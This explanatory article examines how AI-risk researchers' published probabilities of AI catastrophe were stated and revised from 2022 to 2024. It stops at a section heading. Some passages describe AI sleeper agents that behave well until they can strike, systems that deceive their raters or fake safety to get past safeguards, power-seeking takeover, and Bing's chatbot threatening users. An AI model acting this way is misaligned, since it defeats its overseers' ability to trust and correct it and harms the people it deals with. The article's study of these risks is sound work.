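# How concerned researchers revised their published probabilities of AI catastrophe, 2022–2024

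## What the published probabilities measure and what counts as a revision

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. "Doom" has no agreed meaning. Some speakers mean the death of every human, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The term seems to go back to a 2009 comment on the online forum LessWrong, and it reached the newspapers in 2023. Between 2022 and 2024, many researchers who worried about advanced AI published such a probability, and some later published a different one. Whether the second number shows a change of mind depends on what each one measured.

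Most of the published probabilities came after a short series of events. On 30 November 2022 the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (Halpern, 2023) reports that it had a million users within five days and a hundred million monthly users within two months. OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, on 14 March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many academics. Neither document contained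 a probability, so someone with a p(doom) of 2% could have signed either one, as could someone with a p(doom) of 90%.

People often cited reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when explaining their numbers. RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. People pick the answer they prefer from several the model gives, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answers people pick. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), described the method in an August 2023 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours. He had developed a version of it for modern neural networks with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both went on to give well-known p(doom) figures. RLHF worked far better than Leike had hoped. People preferred the answers of a small model trained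 this way to those of a model about a hundred times larger that lacked this training. Leike still expected the method to fail eventually, because it relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, and future systems will do work that people cannot check. The success of ChatGPT therefore gave one researcher grounds to lower an estimate, while another, who had only ever worried about those later systems, kept roughly the same estimate.

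### Event, deadline and condition

A probability of catastrophe has to refer to a specific event, and the events usually chosen overlap but are not the same. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not most people die. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A takeover could leave everyone alive, while a plague that a human group engineered with AI help could cause extinction without a takeover.

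The period a probability covers matters just as much. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. Someone who expects dangerous AI only in the 2040s could think it deadlier than Hubinger does and still give a lower probability for the same decade.

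A probability of catastrophe can also depend on a condition, which speakers often leave out. When the podcaster Liron Shapira asked a guest, Harlan Stewart, for his p(doom), Stewart first distinguished the overall chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone, which he put at 60% to 90%, from the chance of disaster if somebody built a superintelligence tomorrow with current methods. The second probability assumes that the technology arrives and that there is no further progress on safety.

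Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has published enough of his reasoning to show how one set of beliefs produces several numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a post from 2026, defines a "point of no return" after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given the effort companies now put into safety, Alexander thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate the human population. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential, such as a partly misaligned AI, an abhorrent regime with an obedient one, or a war along the way. The chance of an existential catastrophe is then

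0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30) = 0.44.

Alexander also raises his estimate from 20% to 50% for a scenario in which companies pursue safety only as far as normal commercial incentives push them. A reporter could truthfully attribute 20%, 44% or 50% to him on the same day, though he uses 20% as his p(doom). He would give a much lower probability for a catastrophe by 2035, since he thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034.

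Forecasters factor their expectations about governance into these totals differently. Alexander sees a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return. He considered cutting his p(doom) from 20% to 12% for that reason but decided against it, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and delay doesn't lower p(doom) as he counts it. For Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, the 60% he leaves for survival consists largely of the chance that humanity can pause, according to a note to his entry in PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*. Greater hope for a treaty would therefore lower Meindertsma's number but hardly change Alexander's.

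### Two dated answers to the same question

A revision requires two dated answers from the same person to the same question, with different numbers. The question is the same only if the event, deadline and condition are the same. A rolling deadline such as "within ten years" ends two years later when the answer is given in 2024 rather than 2022, so the number can rise simply because the window has moved closer to the date at which the speaker expects powerful AI.

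Many apparent changes of mind fail this test. If a researcher's first public estimate is 20%, given in May 2023, it doesn't show whether they reached that figure that spring or had held it since 2015. If they add that they used to be at 5%, that is some evidence of a change, but it relies on memory and can't be checked against an earlier document. A remark such as "I have become much more worried" indicates the direction of a change but not its size.

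Reworded questions are the most misleading, because they leave two real, dated numbers that look like a trend. In mid-March 2023 Alexander listed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, at 10–20%. About seven weeks later Fortune (2023) reported that Christiano saw something closer to a "50-50 chance of doom". These figures don't show a revision, or alarm at GPT-4, which came out between the two reports, because they answer different questions. In the later one, Christiano was talking about the period shortly after AI systems reach human level, and he was using "doom" for more than extinction.

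### A snapshot from the day before GPT-4

Alexander published his list on 13 March 2023 in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. The post refers to GPT-4, which OpenAI released the next day, as a model that "will probably be better". The list is therefore a convenient record of what people were saying three and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

| Entry | Figure | Kind of answer |
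|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% | One person's estimate |
| William MacAskill, philosopher | 3% | One person's estimate |
| Machine learning researchers | 5–10% | Median from a survey led by Katja Grace |
| Paul Christiano | 10–20% | One person's estimate |
| People working in AI alignment | About 30% | An average |
| Scott Alexander | About 33% | His own estimate that "we die" |
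| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% | One person's estimate |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy | 50% | Answer to "a somewhat related question" |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 90% | Alexander's impression of his view |

Alexander introduced the list by referring to the risk of human extinction, and gave no deadline or condition for any entry. Alexander's own label excludes Karnofsky from the comparison. In August 2022, Karnofsky had said only that, if very powerful AI arrives soon, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Some compilers have since recorded this as a personal p(doom) of 10–90%, although Karnofsky was describing which of other people's opinions he found unreasonable.

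The two group figures cannot show an individual revision either, since a median can move when different people answer. The Yudkowsky entry is Alexander's guess. By December 2023 Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023) had Yudkowsky above 95%, but the two figures don't show that he grew more pessimistic after GPT-4, because only the second is his own estimate. Aaronson's 2% is also hard to compare with his later figures. By October 2026 he was giving 5% to 50%, depending on the definition of doom, and counting all sorts of scenarios in which humans ruin themselves and AI plays some causal part. Some of the increase may reflect greater worry, but the wider definition would have raised the number anyway.

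Alexander's own 33% is more useful, because he explained on Astral Codex Ten what went into it. In his hopeful case, many generations of AI come between the systems of 2023 and one able to kill everybody. Some of them would be as clever as the greatest human scientists and cooperative enough to help solve alignment, or would fail alarmingly enough to make people slow down. The pessimistic case is the same except that some of the helpers are "sleeper agents", which behave well until they have a chance to strike. Alexander thought that which case comes true depends on matters such as how early AIs develop single-minded goals, whether people can check an alignment solution they could not have invented, and whether progress stays gradual. It also depends on what people do after catching a few sleeper agents. He was not very hopeful about their response, though a little more so after seeing the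 public's reaction to the comparatively mild misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

The Bing remark is about society's response, while the others are about alignment and the pace of progress. Good news about one of these and bad news about another could have left his total at 33% even as his view of the problem changed a good deal.

Alexander's change from 33% to 20% in 2026 comes close to a proper revision, because both numbers have dates and both concern AI killing off humanity. The 20% assumes that AI gets past the point of no return, while the 33% came with no stated assumption of this kind. If AI can only wipe people out after passing that point, his 2026 probability without the assumption can be no higher than 20%, which implies a drop on the original question too. Still, Alexander wrote in 2023 that he went back and forth more than he could justify, and in 2026 he conceded that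 he might be attached to 20% partly because it sounds neither too high nor too low. The 20% also dates from well after 2024, so it can't settle how the arrival of GPT-4 affected him.

### What a wide range can hide

Leike's case shows that a published range may reveal little. Five days after ChatGPT came out, Leike (2022) gave five reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. First, he argued that AI had developed in a favourable direction, because language models contain a great deal of knowledge about human values that the game-playing agents researchers once expected would have lacked. Second, people only needed to align a system good enough to help with the rest of the problem. Third, checking such a system's work should be easier than doing it. Fourth, researchers could measure their progress and improve step by step. Fifth, language models would become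 capable enough to contribute. He also warned that success with systems weaker than humans is compatible with failure once they are stronger. He did not attach a probability of catastrophe to any of the five reasons.

Eight months later, in an 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked Leike what his p(doom) was and whether it had gone up or down over the past year. Leike replied that the question wasn't very useful and that his answer would depend more on his mood than on anything in the world. Wiblin then offered his own guess, more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike said he would probably give that range too. The "10–90%" beside Leike's name on lists of p(doom) comes from this exchange.

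In odds, 10% is 1 to 9 and 90% is 9 to 1, which differ by a factor of 81. Evidence that multiplied someone's odds of catastrophe by five would move them from 20% to about 56%, and they could still quote the same 10–90% range. Leike may have become more hopeful that year, less hopeful, or neither. His stated optimism doesn't settle which, because it was mostly about the technical work. In the same interview, he said he thought his team's approach was pretty likely to succeed, but that things might still go badly if another developer built an unaligned system, or if companies used well-aligned AI to increase shareholder returns while ordinary people lost out.

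Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a narrower range. In October 2023 the newsletter Newcomer quoted him as putting the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" between 10% and 25%. In September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term and put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. That is higher than the middle of his first range, 17.5%, but the same as its upper end. If his private estimate in 2023 was 10%, his odds tripled, from 1:9 to 1:3, even though both figures fall within the range he first gave.

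The event is no better defined, since "really, really badly" could cover outcomes well short of a civilizational catastrophe. Amodei also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", which leaves no probability for a mixed result, so he was probably offering a rough split between good and bad rather than a considered forecast. His estimate may have changed between the two dated statements, but they do not document a revision.

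### Why compiled lists mislead

Most people see these numbers in lists, which usually leave out the differences in wording even when they warn that the estimates differ. PauseAI warns that contributors use different definitions and often specify no time horizon. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* similarly cautions readers about comparing entries directly.

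The first detail that lists of these estimates tend to lose is the date. PauseAI's list gives no date for most of its entries, and it places a 2021 average from 44 AI safety researchers on the same scale as a 2023 average from machine learning researchers. It also combines Geoffrey Hinton's earlier mention of 10% and his later "kinda 50-50" on whether the outcome will be good into a single entry, even though he may have changed his estimate between the two. Dates that are listed can be wrong. One widely copied online table dates Leike's 10–90% to 12 July 2023. In the interview, Wiblin said that OpenAI had announced Leike's new project two weeks earlier, and the announcement came out on 5 July, which puts the interview around 19 July. Unless Leike had already given the same range somewhere else, the table's date is about a week too early.

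Press reports that repeat an estimate can change both the number and the event it refers to. Axios described Amodei's 25% in 2025 as the chance that AI destroys humanity and said he had given 25% before, although his earlier figure was a range with 25% at the top. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the outcome in the same remark as a "society-ending disaster". Windows Central presented the 25% straight after his predictions about white-collar unemployment. On 9 September 2026 Axios published two articles, one of which gave Amodei's estimate as 25% and the other as 10–25%. A careful reader relying only on these reports could conclude that his estimate had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

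Selection is harder to correct, because a list doesn't show who is missing from it. Alexander said his own list wrongly made everyone except Yudkowsky look as if they were at 50% or below, because he couldn't think of other pessimists who were both famous and on record with a number. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) worried about a selection effect in which arguments people discover and pass on. If those who find the case for catastrophe compelling spend years refining it, and those who don't work on something else, newcomers meet a polished case for catastrophe and very little against it. Sempere still considered the risk important, but he objected to estimates such as 80% by 2070.

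Similar selection affects which revisions get published. Interviewers ask well-known concerned researchers for their estimates, and ask again after something dramatic happens. Researchers whose estimates have changed a lot often write about the change themselves. A researcher whose estimate was 15% in both 2022 and 2024 has little reason to publish the second figure, so the published pairs of estimates probably overstate how much concerned researchers changed their minds.

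## Joe Carlsmith: from 5% to more than 10%

Joe Carlsmith is one of the few concerned researchers who published two dated estimates of the same risk. In April 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He explained the first estimate in unusual detail, so it is possible to work out what could have raised it. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months after the second estimate, so ChatGPT can't have caused the change.

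Carlsmith, a philosopher, was working at Open Philanthropy at the time, on a team that examined the beliefs behind the grantmaker's spending on AI.

### Six claims and their probabilities

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is about the danger that AI systems will seek power. An AI system that pursues a goal usually has a reason to gain power, because money, computers and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. An ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination can be hard to clean up, but if people lost control of a capable AI system with the wrong goals, the system would also have a reason to resist their attempts to regain it.

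The argument covers only systems that make and carry out plans, outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and understand the world well enough to see how power over people would affect their plans. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six claims about such systems, each time assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim about the years up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
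|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
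| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives almost no argument in the report for the 65% at the top. He took it from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy research, and invited readers to substitute their own. He gave 80% to strong incentives mainly because many of the jobs people want AI to do seem to require planning and a good understanding of the world. He left the other 20% for the possibility that collections of narrow systems could do that work without anything that counts as an agent.

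Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty a probability of only 40%, though he saw two serious obstacles to alignment. He explained them in a March 2022 talk for a student group at Harvard, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. The first is that developers have to reward something they can measure, such as human approval, and a system much cleverer than its raters could win their approval by deceiving them. The second is that a system can do well in training without acquiring the goal its developers were trying to reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented condoms to avoid pregnancy.

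On the other hand, a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, not in every imaginable one. Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, that tests would expose many problems, and that fear of lawsuits and regulation would put companies off systems they didn't trust. He considered it possible that a system would pretend to be safe to get past these safeguards, but he thought this was a fairly specific behaviour that people would be looking for.

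Carlsmith thought that if unsafe systems turned out to be much easier to build than safe ones and still tempting to use, some would probably do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars, or about six Hurricane Katrinas. He expected smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings, and he thought developers would have strong reasons to avoid such a large disaster. But he was pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change, and he expected the least responsible developers to put pressure on everyone else.

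A trillion-dollar disaster falls far short of humanity permanently losing control. After serious accidents, companies might recall products and governments might ban whole classes of system. Carlsmith noted that nuclear accidents helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power, and that people have held back from human cloning largely for ethical reasons. Such corrections could fail if AI improved very quickly, or if safe systems cost more or did less than risky ones, so that careful developers fell behind. He put the chance that a disaster on this scale would lead to a permanent loss of control at 40%. He spent little time on the final claim, but acknowledged that someone could doubt it if they expected the AIs that took over to create a good future.

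Multiplying the six probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six claims. His estimate excluded other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people misusing an obedient system. He also warned readers not to rely on the number. When he tried low and high probabilities for the claims, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

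### The revision of spring 2022

At the Harvard talk in March 2022, Carlsmith said that he had become more worried since writing the report and now put the probability above 10%. He had raised his probabilities "especially for premises two through five": the incentives to build these systems, the difficulty of making them safe, the chance of a trillion-dollar failure, and the chance that such a failure grows into a permanent loss of human control. He said he hadn't settled on the new values. In May he added a note to the report with the new total, but gave no reasons and no new probability for any of the six premises.

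Without those values nobody can reconstruct the second estimate, but the arithmetic of the first limits the possible explanations for the increase. If Carlsmith had become certain that the relevant systems would exist by 2070 and had changed nothing else, his total would have risen from 5.1% to 7.9%. Adding back two points for other scenarios would leave it just short of 10%. Shorter timelines are therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase.

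Modest increases in his probabilities for the four claims he named would be enough to raise the total to 10%. For example, each could rise by 18% of its old value, to about 94%, 47%, 77% and 47%. By his own description, the revision was mostly about how hard these systems would be to make safe and how badly people would handle them, and much less about when they would arrive.

Carlsmith also worried that the way he had divided the argument into steps was lowering his 5% estimate. The number of steps is partly arbitrary, and anyone unwilling to be confident about individual steps will get a lower total by using more of them.

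### The objection to multiplying many steps

Someone who never goes above 80% on an uncertain claim will get at most 51% for an argument with three steps, 26% if they split the same argument into six, and 11% if they split it into ten. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, which also covers two other problems. First, people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened. The 40% for a permanent loss of control should apply to a world where people have already built dangerous systems, failed to act on the warnings and suffered a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster who pictures today's world plus one accident will probably choose too low a number. Second, a catastrophe can happen even if one of the steps doesn't. Carlsmith listed all of these problems in the report.

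Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected two days after Carlsmith posted the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on an online forum on 28 April 2021. Bensinger replied that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that it won't happen. He argued that if the catastrophe is on its way, a long and careful study shouldn't produce that much confidence in the opposite unless something is wrong with its method. He accepted that some predictions deserve such confidence. If an urn holds balls of seventeen colours, it is reasonable to be about 95% sure that the next one won't be magenta.

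In the discussion of the draft, Carlsmith answered that 5% might be too low but might also be too high, and that only the detailed evidence could settle which. He gave the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Carlsmith argued that people should give Bob's next prediction a low probability, even if it turns out to be right. He also thought that refusing to split up an argument has its own drawback, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

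In the report's appendix, Carlsmith had also tried a version with only three steps. He gave 65% to the systems being possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to his original 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, since he already knew the longer version's answer and had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across versions. He said the exercise probably didn't do much to remove the bias.

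The third problem, that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the six claims is false, may have mattered more. In his replies to comments on the draft, Carlsmith said he didn't think the cases of this kind that he had in mind made up more than about half of the risk. The report had added only a percentage point or two for them. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%, so he could have got close to his 2022 estimate without changing any of the six probabilities.

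A forecaster in the same discussion defended splitting questions up, saying that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and that going through the steps usually brings their estimates down to a more accurate level. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's six claims before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided that about 4% was more accurate, according to the Alignment Newsletter. The two men evidently judged the individual steps similarly, but since both used the same steps, their agreement can't show whether the steps push estimates down.

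All six of Carlsmith's claims describe things that have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland argued that it makes more sense to ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a similar complaint. The choice of question can change the estimate enormously. If humanity needs five things to go right, and a forecaster who is reluctant to go above 80% gives each an 80% chance, the result is a 33% chance of success and a 67% chance of failure. The multiplication is valid for either question, so the rules of probability can't settle whether catastrophe or safety requires more separate things to happen.

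Others think 5% is far too high. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for this kind of catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes that version. If Thorstad is right, the probabilities for dangerous power-seeking are too high, however many steps the argument has. In the Harvard talk, Carlsmith said that some reviewers of his report put the chance of doom by 2070 at 70% or 80%, while others thought it very low.

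### Why expected worry should count now

Carlsmith (2023) explained the revision more fully in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, published on 8 May 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had realized fairly soon after publishing the report that 5% was too low. He gave a 65% chance that the dangerous systems would exist by 2070, so a total risk of 5% meant that the risk if they did exist was only about 8%. He was in effect predicting that he would look at machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion and feel about 92% sure that things would be fine. When he imagined being in that position, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

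This is a problem because a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who expects new evidence to make them more worried on average should raise their probability now.

Carlsmith illustrated the rule with GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should be

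(0.80 × 0.50) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.42.

People can easily end up much lower. A frighteningly clever model may not seem very frightening while it is still years away, so the same person might guess that it would raise their estimate only to 20%, which makes today's figure 18%. Then the model appears and they jump to 50%. In principle, this mistake could lose them money. Suppose they agree in advance that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. They expect to value the ticket at $20 by then, but they end up valuing it at $50 and still have to sell it for $30.

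People can follow the rule and still expect their probability to move in a particular direction. In Carlsmith's essay, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. Further along, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. They should therefore be 80% confident that their estimate will rise to 10%. The average is still 8%, because there is also a 20% chance that it will fall to zero. People who think that powerful AI is likely but will probably turn out safe are in a similar position. They can expect to become more worried as AI improves, but only slightly.

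The rule also limits how likely people should think a large increase is. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold, since otherwise those cases alone would bring the average above today's number. Thorstad had once put the risk at one in five million. By Carlsmith's calculation, anyone with that estimate should see at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

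Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled within about a year. By his rule, he should have thought in 2021 that such a change was less than 50% likely. He wondered whether he had seen enough worrying evidence in between to justify it. Perhaps he had, he wrote, but he might also simply have been wrong, in which case it was better to say "oops" than to defend the old number. So the revision may have been at least partly the correction of a mistake he could have spotted in 2021.

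Changing either number would remove the inconsistency and satisfy the rule, though. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate at home, because they should expect to overreact. Carlsmith considered this possibility and said that whether to trust his future self was a judgment call. He chose to trust that future self, who will have much more information about AI, and said he would do the same if his future self turned out to be less afraid. Readers who expect to overreact to a very capable machine could accept his mathematics and keep their original 5%.

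### Seeing the new models

Language models had been improving fairly steadily, and Carlsmith had expected rapid progress to continue, so his explicit beliefs gave him little reason to be surprised by the models that appeared around the time of ChatGPT. But when he first tried one, part of him was surprised anyway, and the danger began to feel real.

He noticed the same reaction in April 2023, when he opened a paper about a simulated town where 25 AI characters held a Valentine's Day party. He immediately felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. A friend had told him months earlier that AI agents would soon be living in simulations, and he hadn't doubted it, so he learned almost nothing new from the paper. But it gave him a concrete example to picture.

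Carlsmith had once treated his lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. By 2023 he gave it less weight, because people often fail to feel things that they know. A young soldier may know that trenches are miserable and that friends will probably die, and still be shocked by the war. Everyone knows they will die, but a doctor's estimate in months can change how they live. Sometimes the real thing is less alarming than the idea of it, as when AI that would have sounded frightening a few years earlier seems harmless because the rest of the world is still ordinary.

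Some events in early 2023 resembled predictions that worried researchers had long made. Microsoft's Bing chatbot manipulated and threatened people, and the company's chief executive announced that a race had begun. Carlsmith wrote that he had become more worried at a gut level over those months. But he also noted that the public had been more sympathetic to concerns about AI than some pessimists had expected.

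Carlsmith didn't attach a new probability to any of this. The only increase he described in the essay was the one he had made by the spring of 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 plainly affected how he felt, but he didn't publish a revised estimate. On his own theory, he didn't necessarily need to revise it, because models that improve about as fast as someone expects give them little reason to change their estimate.

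### Later statements

Carlsmith kept the same figure when he shortened the report for an Oxford University Press book. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he put the risk that he would live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity at greater than 10%. His earlier estimate covered the period up to 2070, so the two differ slightly in scope.

In November 2025, Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, about his move to work on the principles that guide the behaviour of Anthropic's AI model Claude. He wrote that the technology Anthropic and similar companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. This estimate is harder to compare with his earlier ones because he set no deadline and didn't limit it to AI systems that seek power.

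Carlsmith had also spent much of the previous year working out what he considered the most promising plan for making superintelligent AI safe, and he said this had made him more pessimistic. The plan works only if the problem turns out to be easier than he thinks anyone can count on, or if people can get less powerful AI systems to solve it. Those systems would have to make enormous scientific progress very quickly, while their work became harder for people to check and some of them might be trying to undermine it. He didn't say how much this had changed his probability. An increase from 11% to 40% would fit both "more than 10%" in 2022 and "double-digit" in 2025.

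## Paul Christiano: separate numbers for takeover, deaths and a ruined future

In one week of April 2023, Paul Christiano estimated the chances of several kinds of AI catastrophe, and newspapers reported the results as if they answered a single question. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future at 46%. His estimates from 2019 and 2021 measured something else, but they suggest that any increase was small and happened before ChatGPT came out.

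Christiano had led the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. He left in 2021 to do more theoretical research, and by 2023 he was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

### How the three totals overlap

Christiano published the numbers on 27 April 2023 in a short post called *My views on "doom"*. People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and he wanted to answer several versions of the question in one place. A reader's post, *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, reprints his list with diagrams.

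Christiano's 22% for takeover includes 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, which covers anything that happens before human mental work is basically obsolete. The other 7% is for a later takeover, in which the systems humans build behave acceptably but build smarter ones that don't. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, he had explained why he separates the two. He said that an AI designing its own successor will be smarter than the people who designed it and will have a fair chance to solve the problem itself, so he didn't consider the successor part of his job. In 2023 he wrote that only the 15% had much to do with his work. He didn't recommend deferring to it, and he recommended deferring to his other numbers even less.

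The 20% is his probability that most humans, meaning more than half, die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. It is the sum of 11% for deaths involving a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, that result from building AI or from the rapid change soon afterwards.

Christiano reached 46% by adding the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without a takeover, and another 15% for humanity ruining its future in other ways during very fast technological change. His examples were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Many outcomes count towards more than one total, so it helps to split them into cases that don't overlap.

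| Outcome | Probability | Part of the 22% for takeover? | Part of the 20% for mass death? | Part of the 46% for a ruined future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity ruins its future in another way | 15% | No | No | Yes |
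| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |

The 11% for a takeover that most people survive comes from subtracting 11% from 22%. The subtraction is slightly imprecise, because Christiano set a ten-year limit on the deaths but not on takeover. When a reader pointed this out, he replied that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years. He was also imprecise in counting the 9% towards a ruined future as if it meant extinction, since humanity might recover from a war that killed 60% of people.

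By these numbers, most people survive in about half of all takeovers. Christiano's main reason was that AI systems might care about humans a little, for instance because their values turn out messy or include some ordinary morality. He still expected life to be pretty bad for people in a world run by systems that don't care much about them.

Christiano worked on the danger of takeover by systems that humans build, which makes up only a third of the 46%. One reader, whose own estimate was 80–90%, had assumed that Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%.

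All these probabilities assume that people will try to prevent a catastrophe. In the discussion below the post, Christiano said that without any such effort, the chance of takeover by human-built systems would be about 50% rather than 15%. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80–90% likely. He wasn't sure "no effort" described a coherent scenario, though, because it is hard to separate government policy from the precautions a company would take to make a good product.

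### Two numbers from one podcast

Five days before the post, Adams and Hoffman (2023) released *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, an interview on Bankless, their cryptocurrency podcast. Bove (2023) quoted two of Christiano's answers in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*. Christiano saw a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with "many, most humans dead", and something closer to a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level.

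The post shows how Christiano's two podcast estimates are compatible. It gives an 11% probability to a takeover that kills most people, near the bottom of the podcast's 10–20% range. Its 46% for a ruined future is close to the podcast's 50-50, and includes that 11% along with takeovers that people survive, wars, and dystopias that humans create for themselves. The small differences between the podcast and the post are what you'd expect from someone speaking in round numbers, so they aren't evidence that he changed his mind in five days.

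Journalists who reported only one of Christiano's answers gave very different impressions of his view. Hoffman, in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, mentioned only the 10–20%, which he described as the chance that misaligned AI leads to a catastrophic outcome for the human race. The Independent ran the headline *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* and wrote of a significant chance that the technology would destroy humanity. It quoted the 50% accurately but applied it to the wrong event, since Christiano's own probability for most humans dying was 20%.

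TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity* included both numbers and some of the conversation around them. The podcast hosts had asked about Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario, in which AI transforms the world extremely quickly. Christiano said his own view was a little less extreme, described change that speeds up in stages, and then gave 50-50 as his overall estimate. He later explained that he wrote the post largely because people were misinterpreting the numbers from the podcast.

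Christiano's 10–20% answer matches his entry on the Astral Codex Ten list from March, so his 50-50 answer doesn't show that his estimate jumped after GPT-4.

### What he had said in 2019 and 2021

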